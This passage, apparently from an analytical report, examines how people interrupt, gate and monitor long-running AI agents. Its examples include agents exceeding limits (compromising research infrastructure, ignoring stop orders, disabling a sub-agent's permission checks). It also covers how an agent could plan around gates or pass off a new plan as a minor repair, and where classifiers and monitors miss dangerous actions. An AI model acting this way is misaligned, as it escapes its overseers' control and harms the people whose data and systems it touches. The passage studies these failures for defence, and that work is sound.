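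That ranking is the right response to agents that treat every obstacle as something to get past. But a draft code is not evidence of how models behave, and Microsoft had not yet used this one in training when it published the 37-page draft in September. The company intends the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

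Even a model that accepts every stop may keep working if it doesn't recognise one. If the data manager had cut off the agent's access to the file server on Saturday, the agent would have seen an error message much like the one from the broken export tool, and might have looked for another way in. A plain notice that the manager had stopped the task would have been clearer. The stronger models in Santos-Grueiro's tests almost always respected a withdrawn approval once they received a notice.

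A stop is also more reliable when it doesn't depend on the model to carry it out. When an agent was deleting Summer Yue's email, her typed orders failed to stop it. A stop button in the harness can end the agent's run however the model responds.

### Who notices that something is wrong?

In the off-switch game, the robot announces what it wants to do and waits for an answer, so the game models an approval gate more than an interruption. When someone interrupts an agent mid-task, the agent usually hasn't announced anything, and the person has to discover the problem alone. *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the person has a reasonable idea of what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by drawing the action's value at random and revealing it only to the person. But the manager in the migration knew less than the agent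 did about what was happening to the shared folder.

With the same numbers, the value of being able to interrupt the robot depends on how often someone notices a bad action in time. If the robot acts without asking, and a perfect judge notices and stops a share *n* of the bad actions before they do any harm, the expected value is 1 + 6*n*. That is 2.5 if the judge notices one bad action in four, and 7 if the judge notices them all. If the judge notices 13.6% of them in time, the expected value is 1.8, the same as for the careless reviewer in the table who sees every request.

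Orseau and Armstrong also leave this problem outside their theory. They use I for the decision to interrupt, and suggest that it could come from an operator's signal or a program that detects when a robot is close to a cliff. It is reasonable to assume such a signal for a robot near a cliff, but for an agent on a long office task, working out when to interrupt is most of the difficulty. Some systems use automated monitors that can pause a session, but a monitor also has to detect the problem.

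Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code and how often they stepped in. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

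Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on the increase and concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

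The study can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Most interruptions seem to have had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user had received enough help. Claude sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

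A larger problem for long tasks is that most of these users were probably at their screens. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 in October 2025. Someone who waits 45 seconds for an answer can easily see that the agent has gone the wrong way, but that is little evidence that anyone would notice nine hours into an overnight run. In a second dataset, covering customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic regards even these figures as upper bounds.

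The practice may also have changed since February, when new users started with manual approval of every action. Anthropic's automated check is now the default on most plans, so new users may never form the habit of reading each action.

OpenAI's figures suggest that longer tasks still need people. In its September report on research inside the company, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. A program judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI presents the interventions as steering, so many were probably corrections or new instructions rather than emergency stops. Those tasks might have succeeded without help, but a success rate for such tasks usually describes an agent and a person working together, so a firm that leaves the agent alone overnight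 shouldn't expect to match it.

Human attention is also getting scarcer. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent all day watching an average share of those agents could give each one about two and a half hours.

OpenAI has also had to interrupt agents on a much larger scale. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company had the power to stop its agents, but by the time it did, they had already done what it wanted to prevent. The shutdown also halted everyone's work on that service, not just the agents that had caused the problem.

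### When the agent stops itself to ask

When an agent stops to ask a question, people don't have to notice for themselves that it needs their input. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

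In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches, and in another 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results. It stopped to get approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Claude therefore seems to ask mainly about how to do the task, and the agent in the migration had no doubt about how to free disk space.

Supervisors may intervene less often because the agent is making fewer mistakes or because they are paying less attention, so a drop in interventions is not necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

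### Stopping halfway

The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, which is a harmless simplification for a robot that hasn't started. Once a task is under way, stopping can itself do damage. In the earlier example, the action was worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If stopping is now worth −15 because it leaves customer orders split between two databases, a perfect judge will still stop a bad action, since −15 is better than −20, but the value of deferring to the judge falls from 7 to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If stopping is worth −25, the judge should let even the bad action finish, so the off switch adds no value.

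The consequences of stopping an agent change as the task goes on. While the agent is copying records into the new database, the manager can safely stop it at any time, because nobody uses that database yet and the agent can empty it and start again. Stopping the agent while it is overwriting the shared folder saves the remaining files but doesn't restore the ones already overwritten. If the agent overwrites 20 files a second and the manager takes five minutes to read an alert and respond, 6,000 files are lost. Stopping needs the most care while staff are moving from the old database to the new one.

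Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, describes a control that partly addresses this problem. Users can pause the agent immediately or let it finish the current step, and can then resume or cancel the task. Finishing the step is better if the agent is halfway through writing a file, but stopping immediately is better if the step itself is a mistake. To choose correctly, the user has to work out which case applies, and may have only seconds to do so.

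Stopping the agent also doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. The agent may have launched a copying script on a server, passed work to sub-agents or scheduled a job for later. If the stop button reaches only the model, all of these will go ahead with nothing supervising them. The harness therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started and a way to stop each item safely.

Orseau and Armstrong also consider interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at two. Besides tolerating the stop, the agent should then put its current work in order beforehand to minimize the damage. They suggest that this "may require a completely different solution", since safe interruptibility has the agent learn as if it will never be interrupted again. An agent that learns this way has no reason to leave its work in a state that someone else can pick up.

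Engineers can borrow partial solutions from other fields. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole or not at all, so an interruption leaves no half-made change. Before each phase of a longer task, an agent can copy everything it is about to alter and record how to restore it. In the migration, the agent would have had to copy the shared folder before clearing it, but the disk was already full. When an agent can't make a phase reversible, it has a good reason to ask before starting it.

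Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But long tasks contain many calls. At that rate, a task of 90 tool calls, the average in AgencyBench, would include about 0.7 irreversible actions, though they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Stopping an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent. The agent can send a correction, which repairs some of the damage if the first message had the wrong price, but none if it contained another customer's medical records.

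## How could checkpoints be redrawn during a task?

Interruptions can come too late, and gates planned in advance miss steps that nobody foresaw. A checkpoint added during the task could cover such a step, but only if a person or program notices in time that the plan has changed. The procedure below combines proposals from military planning, automated planning and access control. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but not the whole procedure.

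1. Record what each approval assumes.
2. Watch those assumptions while the agent works.
3. When one fails, find the later steps and approvals that rest on it, and suspend them.
4. Decide whether to repair the plan, write a new one or pass the decision to a person.
5. Show the reviewer what changed and why.
6. Set new gates, each with a scope and an expiry condition.

Developers can already build agents that change their own plans. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure agent design, describes a loop in which a language model reviews the original plan after every step and chooses to continue, write a new plan or declare the task complete. The guide treats human review as a separate pattern, so an agent built with only the loop carries out its second plan without the approval that the first one needed.

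### Recording and watching assumptions

The idea of recording and watching assumptions comes from a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. They consider an assumption important if the plans would need to change significantly when it is false. Dewar calls these important assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book of the same title.

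Few organisations write down all their assumptions, so planners have to infer them from documents and interviews. To test whether an approval depends on an assumption, they can ask whether the reviewer would have answered differently if it had been false. The data manager's approval of the copying in the weekend migration, for example, depended on the records coming from the live database, though nobody had written that down.

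The planners then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Shell, which was considering a large platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, but they could fall if European countries dropped an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev, so they could treat a change of leadership in Moscow as a warning before cheap gas arrived.

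A signpost has to be unambiguous and genuine, like an error message from the export tool. But no event would have revealed that two other departments kept files in the shared backup folder, so someone would have had to check who owned the files. Agents can also disregard or misread the evidence available to them, as Claude models did with signs that a supposed simulation was connected to the real internet.

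Partly for that reason, the agent shouldn't be the only one monitoring signposts. Dewar and colleagues point out that the planners are often not the best people to do this, and that the Army might leave the monitoring of foreign technology to the intelligence services. In the migration, the database server could have reported where the copied records came from. Similarly, in *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, an agent's assertion that an earlier action succeeded can't make up for a missing effect.

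An agent can't watch everything that might change. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planning program that records the reasons for its decisions and monitors only the facts behind those reasons. If a plan includes landing a helicopter in Pittsburgh, which requires clear weather, the program watches for fog there and ignores the weather in cities that played no part in the decision.

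It also watches the facts that led it to reject alternatives. If it preferred to land in Washington but decided against it because of bad weather, it reconsiders when the weather clears. This could have helped in the migration. If the agent had recorded on Friday that it rejected Thursday's backup for being out of date, that reason would have been on file when it turned to the same backup on Saturday.

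Veloso and colleagues describe three ways a planner can respond to a change. It can add steps, cut steps that have become unnecessary, or switch to an alternative it had rejected. If the goal is to load every package in Pittsburgh and another package arrives, the planner has to add a step to load it. The migration likewise had to bring every current customer into the new database. A monitor on the customer list would have detected anyone who signed up after the backup and prompted the agent to copy them too.

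Veloso and colleagues tested the method on small artificial problems and simple military ones. Monitoring let the program switch to shorter plans when conditions improved and correct plans that would otherwise have been faulty. All the changes happened during planning, before the program had acted. They also left open how to decide whether a change deserves a response, which is the most consequential decision for an agent under supervision.

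### How far does the damage spread?

When an assumption fails, stopping the whole task is usually excessive. Shajari proposes a graph that links each part of an agent's authority to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If market turmoil undermines one set of tests, the system reconsiders only the authority that depended on those tests. The evidence may still be sound but no longer apply, like the row counts on Sunday.

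Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how far damage can spread through a plan. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, and the paper tests a mathematical model, not deployed agents. If one step fails at random, the average number of steps that need rechecking is:

steps to recheck = 1 + R/n

Here n is the number of steps remaining, and R is the number of ordered pairs of steps in which the second depends on the first, directly or through other steps. The 1 is the failed step itself, and R/n is the average number of steps that depend on it.

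In a single chain of 20 steps, 19 steps depend on the first, 18 on the second, and so on down to 0. These add up to 190, so a failure at one step means rechecking an average of 1 + 190/20 = 10.5 steps, including the failed one. If the same 20 steps form four separate chains of five, each chain has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 dependencies. The total is then 40, and the average falls to 1 + 40/20 = 3. An agent that splits its work into independent parts therefore leaves fewer steps to recheck after a failure.

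A particular failure can affect more or fewer steps than the average. The formula gives 2.5 for the migration, a chain of four steps, but the export came first, so its failure affected all four. The count is an upper limit, though, if a substitute has exactly the same effect as the failed step. A second export tool reading the same live database would have left the rest of the plan intact. Thursday's backup didn't have the same effect because it lacked Friday's customers.

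The same tracing works for approvals. The change of source affected both the approval of the copying and the comparison planned for Sunday. But a graph of the plan contains only the dependencies someone entered. The two departments' files were not part of the plan, so tracing would not have reached them.

### Repair, replan or escalate?

An agent with a broken plan can change it as little as possible or make a new one. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) argues that keeping a new plan close to the old one is valuable in itself, and presents a program that repairs plans instead of replacing them. Tewari reports that in one set of the paper's benchmark runs, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. Someone who had approved the original plan would have had far less to review after a repair.

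Travel planning shows a similar difference. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took itineraries that had already been accepted and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. With one disruption, a repair program and the best replanner, which used a Gemini model, succeeded about equally often (96.8% and 97.0% of cases). Successful repairs kept about 93% of the original itinerary, while successful replans kept about 65%. With two or three disruptions at once, the replanner succeeded more often than the repair program (93.0% against 89.0%) but kept less of the itinerary (57% against 87%).

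The replanner wasn't told to preserve anything, so one told to keep existing bookings might keep more of them. The trips also hadn't started, whereas an agent halfway through a task has to deal with what it has already done. In 125 cases, the travellers required a hotel that was no longer available, so the right answer was that no valid trip existed. The repair program and the Gemini replanner recognised all of these cases, but the same replanner using a DeepSeek model recognised only 68%. An agent that doesn't recognise that a goal has become impossible won't pass the problem to a person.

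Tewari's model compares repairing, replanning and abandoning the goal, which includes escalating to a person:

value of repairing = V − loss of quality − cost of repair − price × steps changed

value of replanning = V − cost of replanning − price × steps changed

value of abandoning = W

V is the value of carrying out the best plan still available, and W is the value of the best alternative to carrying on. Prior human approval is reflected in what Tewari calls the stability price. People may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it, so each changed step burdens them.

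In an invented example, the best new plan for a 20-step task is worth 100, and escalating is worth 60. Writing the new plan takes effort valued at 2 and changes 16 steps. If the damage is slight, a repair takes effort valued at 1, changes 2 steps and gives a plan worth 96. If the damage is severe, a repair takes effort valued at 6, changes 10 steps and gives a plan worth 70.

| Damage | Price per changed step | Repair | Replan | Escalate | Best choice |
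|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0 | 95 | 98 | 60 | Replan |
| Slight | 1 | 93 | 82 | 60 | Repair |
| Slight | 3 | 89 | 50 | 60 | Repair |
| Severe | 0 | 64 | 98 | 60 | Replan |
| Severe | 1 | 54 | 82 | 60 | Replan |
| Severe | 3 | 34 | 50 | 60 | Escalate |

When the damage is slight, repairing the plan is better than replanning once the penalty per changed step exceeds 3/14, or about 0.21, because repair is 3 units worse in quality and effort combined but changes 14 fewer steps. Tewari proves that the best policy generally has a damage threshold. The agent should repair the plan when the damage is below that threshold. Above it, the agent should replan if a new plan is worth more than abandoning the goal, and abandon the goal otherwise. If the penalty is high enough, repair is better than replanning at any level of damage.

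Language models have made new plans easy to write. In the replanning model, if replanning uses no resources and changing steps carries no penalty, an agent should write a new plan after every disturbance, however small. A reviewer who approved a plan on Friday might find a different one on Saturday morning and another by lunchtime. Tewari therefore recommends penalizing agents for the changes they make.

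The model's penalty for changing the plan has to reflect how people actually review changes. If the manager rereads the whole plan after any change, repair and replanning take equally long to review, so review time is no reason to prefer repair. Repair saves the manager time only if the manager can see which steps changed and trust that the others did not.

When every revision takes effort, an agent should also keep following a slightly outdated plan until the mismatch is large enough to justify revising it. Repairs accumulate what Tewari calls patch debt, as each one makes the plan harder to adapt, until making a new plan is worth the effort. After several repairs, the reviewer should also see the whole plan, because they may have approved each repair without considering them all together.

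In the model, measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's choice. If a failure always ruins most of the plan and replanning is the best fallback, the agent may as well replan at once. But a reviewer might still want the damage measured to know what the agent has already affected.

Tewari's numerical checks included 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model and found no violations of the results. The checks show that the results follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit real agents. Tewari finds the model consistent with the findings of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, but did not fit the model to either dataset.

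A more serious problem for oversight is that the model treats approval only as something that makes a plan harder to change. It doesn't include a reviewer who might catch a mistake in the new plan. The number of changed steps is also a poor measure of danger. In the migration, switching to the backup changed only one step out of four, but it led to the loss of two departments' files. The model can help an agent choose among revisions within the scope of its approvals, but the agent should send any revision outside that scope to a person, however few steps it changes.

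### The migration with redrawn checkpoints

Suppose that on Friday the data manager attaches a short record to each approval.

| Approval | What it assumes | What ends or suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | The agent reads from the live database and writes only to the new database and its own folder | A different source, or an attempt to write anywhere else |
| Switch off the old database | The new database contains every customer in the old one, and nobody has used the old one since the copying | A failed comparison, or a new entry in the old database |

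On Saturday morning the export tool fails. The agent is allowed to run it again because that changes nothing in the record. When the tool fails a second time, the agent prepares to load Thursday's backup. The harness compares the new source with the record and suspends the copying. It also marks the comparison and the shutdown for another review, because both depend on the copy.

The agent now looks for a repair. Thursday's backup contains most of the records, and the old database is still running, so the agent could load the backup and then update it with every change since. The backup won't fit on the disk unless the agent clears the shared folder, which the approval doesn't cover. It could instead load the records in smaller batches, but this would take until Sunday afternoon.

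The manager receives one request covering all of this. It shows the old source next to the new one, the reason for the change, and the approvals that the harness has suspended. The manager also learns from it that clearing the shared folder would be faster but would delete files belonging to two other departments. The manager has no right to approve that deletion and chooses the batches instead.

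The new approval covers loading the backup and the later changes, in batches, until six o'clock on Sunday. It lapses earlier if the source changes again. The manager also replaces the row counts with a comparison of the customer lists in the two databases, which could reveal a missing customer even if the totals match. If a salesperson enters an order in the old database after the comparison, the approval to switch off that database lapses, and the agent has to copy the order and compare again.

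The example makes the procedure look better than it would in practice, because these records draw on knowledge of what went wrong. A real manager on a Friday evening might not think to write down that the old database should be idle before the shutdown. Limiting where the agent may write required much less foresight, and that limit alone would have protected the shared folder.

### Who may move a checkpoint?

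If the agent decides which changes matter, it partly controls its own supervision. It could leave an inconvenient assumption off the list, judge a failed assumption unimportant, or describe a new plan as a minor repair. It could do any of these without bad intent. For example, the agent in the migration may have seen the backup as another copy of the same records, in which case it had no reason to report a change.

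*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the agent cannot authorize its own changes of plan. The agent submits each change in a structured form, and a separate program checks that the change allows nothing beyond the task the person approved. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since then, the system suspends the work until it has been authorized again.

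One of their examples is an agent repairing a failed software release. It may select unreviewed code, and it may direct users to the code it selected, but a review must happen between those two steps. The agent then rewrites its goal as "production responds", meaning that the live service answers requests, and drops the review. Each remaining action is permitted by itself, but the checking program rejects the new goal before the agent can act on it. The agent in the migration made a similar substitution when it replaced the goal of a complete set of customers with two equal row counts.

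In tests on 96 matched cases, the system prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 where the plan had drifted and completed the other 48, which were harmless. This is a strong result for tasks that someone can describe completely in a fixed vocabulary of actions and conditions. The system doesn't work out what a request in ordinary language permits, so a person or a trusted service must first approve a structured version, and for an office task, writing that version may be most of the work.

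In *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a specification written in advance sets some mandatory reviews. The agents can request others, and so can the orchestrator, the software that coordinates them. The orchestrator can also propose changes to the agents' permissions and to how they work together, but a rule-based program checks each proposal against the specification. The orchestrator can't widen its own limits or switch off the checks, and changing the specification requires separate authorization.

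A prototype was tested in three scenarios. In 75 runs, the agents were deliberately shown tools they had no permission to use. They proposed 187 actions outside their limits, and the prototype blocked all of them. A script stood in for the human reviewer and approved every request, so the test shows that the limits held but not how a real reviewer would have coped.

Under a simpler rule with much the same aim, an agent may add gates but not remove them. An agent that misjudges a situation can then waste the reviewer's time, but it can't cancel a review that someone else required. This rule is a sensible default, but it has gaps.

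An agent can leave a gate in place and plan around it. Suppose the manager's last gate applies when the agent switches off the old database. If the agent changes its plan and reuses the old server's disk, it can wipe the records without giving the command to switch the database off, so the gate is never triggered. This is another reason to put gates on effects, such as making the old records unavailable, instead of on named steps. The rule should also cover the question at each gate, because replacing a hard question with an easy one removes most of the gate's value. The agent could suggest a better question alongside the original and let the manager decide whether to drop the original.

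Gates also pile up if nobody can remove them. Shajari's design can restore an agent's authority as well as reduce it. A trading agent might need approval for every order while markets are in turmoil, then regain its independence, up to a limit set by a person, once the evidence supports it again. A temporary gate can work the same way if whoever creates it specifies the condition for removing it. Something other than the agent must confirm that the condition has been met, or the agent could remove the gate by claiming that the danger had passed.

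### The cost of asking too often

An agent can also weaken a checkpoint by surrounding it with trivial ones. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often late in a session than early on. An overcautious agent that added 50 checkpoints before shutting down the old database would have broken no rule, but the manager would probably have been less able to judge the shutdown by the time the agent asked about it.

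False alarms could also produce many unnecessary requests. A monitor that checks ten assumptions every hour for 48 hours makes 480 checks. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a failure, the manager can expect about ten false alarms. If the monitor waits for two bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the expected number falls to about 0.2. But errors often aren't independent, since a network fault can spoil every reading for an hour or two. Waiting for the second reading is safe only if the harness holds back the affected steps in the meantime.

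Even a real failure may not need a response. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that a traveller won't reach for several hours. The plan wouldn't work now, but the jam may clear before the traveller gets there. A monitor can therefore note when the agent will next rely on an assumption, and alert the manager only if the problem is likely to last until then or if the manager needs the time to arrange an alternative.

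The harness can also combine everything that follows from one failed assumption into a single request, as in the migration example. It needn't repeat a review whose basis is unchanged. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reuses completed reviews as long as their evidence stays the same. Fewer repeated and separate requests would help offset the extra ones required by the staged authorization that Zhou and Zhang suggest.

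The manager might also set a limit of, say, five extra questions for the weekend. The limit would apply only to gates that the agent adds, so that they couldn't use up the attention reserved for the manager's own gates. Once the agent reaches the limit, any step that needs another question should stay suspended while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it. The migration might then finish on Monday afternoon instead of Sunday night. That delay matters, but much less than losing the files in the shared folder would.

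## How well do systems that choose review points during a task work?

Several systems already choose review points while an agent works, but most decide only when a review should happen. Few also change what the reviewer has to judge, which the weekend migration needed on Sunday evening. Most of the evidence comes from the systems' own developers, and each test used a different baseline.

### A classifier in place of the user

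Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, is probably the most widely used of these systems. By November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic says auto mode immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

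The classifier works in two stages, both using the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action, and leaves out the results of commands because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some of the information the agent has. In the migration, it could have detected that the shared folder was outside the project, but it wouldn't have had the list of files showing that two other departments used the folder.

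After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The harness calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running without an interface for reaching a person, the harness ends the run instead.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, an agent would reach twenty false blocks in about 5,000 actions, so a long enough run would trigger human review even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

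The classifier also let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's approval as covering it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix for these mistakes that does more good than harm.

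Auto mode can create a checkpoint that nobody planned. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic picked this example, so it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared real sessions in auto mode with sessions using manual approval, from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't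 explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

Users chose which mode to work in, so the comparison was not randomized. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer at the technology company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm and would look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The bias could also favor manual review, because people may prefer auto mode for long jobs, which give an agent more chances to do damage.

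Differences in flagging could also explain the gap between 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose 63 of 100,000 sessions in each mode include serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they also flag enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

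The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. There is much clearer evidence that auto mode interrupts people less. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

### A monitor for the whole trajectory

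Auto mode's classifier decides whether to allow the next action, while the monitor OpenAI built for its long-running internal model checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Such a monitor could in principle catch something like the thirty $400 purchases.

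OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Besides the two misses described earlier, involving other machines and the command to kill processes, the safeguards missed a case in which the model unnecessarily started a second coding agent with its permission checks switched off.

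OpenAI gives no figures, so "considerably more" could mean a modest improvement or a very large one. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. If the model behaved well the second time, the monitor had nothing to catch. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay is a weak test of how they would handle unfamiliar failures.

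The replay also does not show how often the monitor would pause a session unnecessarily. This matters because OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access, which is reassuring but covers only several weeks of limited use.

### An agent that reviews its own decisions

The review system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* makes the agent stop and examine its own choices. It runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and prompts three kinds of review:

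- An ambiguity review follows when the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out. If the plan leaves an important choice open, the agent asks the user before doing any work that depends on it.
- An adjustment review follows a tool failure, an important ambiguity or a significant change of approach.
- A result review checks whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions. Carrying out a plan triggers it, as do 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of work.

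The adjustment and result reviews happen only when the agent is about to finish its response, so the limits of 10 calls and 5 minutes don't guarantee frequent check-ins. In the 23-hour run from a single prompt that rulestack's developers described, the agent would have crossed both limits early and then worked for most of a day before the review.

The researchers tried the system on five research tasks based on real failures, running Codex once with the reviews and once without. In one task, a tool failed and the agent switched to a substitute that handled random numbers differently from the baseline. Without the reviews, the agent reported that it had used the same settings. With the reviews, it found and corrected the difference, reran the comparison and told the user.

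In another task, similar to the migration, the agent had to check that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, but only because the program had returned a stored answer without contacting the service. The unreviewed agent reported success, while the reviewed agent looked up where the answer had come from and told the user that the live connection was still untested. A similar review on Sunday evening might have shown that both row counts in the migration came from the same backup.

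In the one task where the agent asked the user a question, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found) mattered more. The user chose accuracy, as the unreviewed agent had, so the review gave the user a real decision but didn't change the choice.

Five tasks with one run per condition can't show how often the reviews help. The researchers also chose tasks with a known flaw, so the runs don't show whether the agent asks unnecessary questions when nothing is wrong. Since the agent reviews its own work, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

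### How well do models spot decisions that need a person?

The same paper tests this ability on a larger scale. In one part of its benchmark, eight models read 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models had to identify that decision and point to the evidence for it. Given the raw record, they found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions. A program that sorted the record into linked activities raised the range to 37–61%.

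Longer records were harder. For three of the models, the average share fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The sorting program raised the 42% to about 53%. The median record in the longest third had 86,000 tokens, while an average AgencyBench task uses a million.

The researchers also measured false alarms, using 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with the user and 50 that didn't.

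| Model | Correct alarms, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Correct alarms, sorted record | False alarms, sorted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna raised an alarm about nearly everything. GLM-5.3 did best at telling the two groups apart, but it still missed almost half of the decisions that mattered. Real work probably contains fewer such decisions than the test did. If 10 of 100 sessions contained one, GLM-5.3 with the sorted record would raise about 20 alarms, 5 of them justified. Luna would raise 85, 9 of them justified, and few managers would keep reading that many alarms carefully.

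Better access to the evidence would not fix most of these errors. Every time one of these three models failed to identify the decision correctly in the 100 cut-off sessions, the sorted record it was given had included the relevant evidence.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) has the agent and its overseer learn together when a review is worthwhile. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses whether to go ahead or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust or check. The overseer can change the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the overseer checks.

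Their main theorem concerns an agent that stops asking in some situation and acts on its own instead. If the change benefits the agent, it can't harm the human. The theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which each player's total expected reward splits into two parts:

agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's policy

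When the agent stops asking, the human's policy stays the same, so any gain for the agent must come from the part of the payoff it shares with the human. The human gains the same amount from that part, but the rest of the human's payoff could still fall. The theorem rules this out by assuming that it never decreases when the agent acts instead of asking, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. Suppose the shared part rises by 3, so the agent gains 3. The human also gains 3 if the rest of their payoff stays the same, but loses 2 if it falls by 5 because they benefited from being asked.

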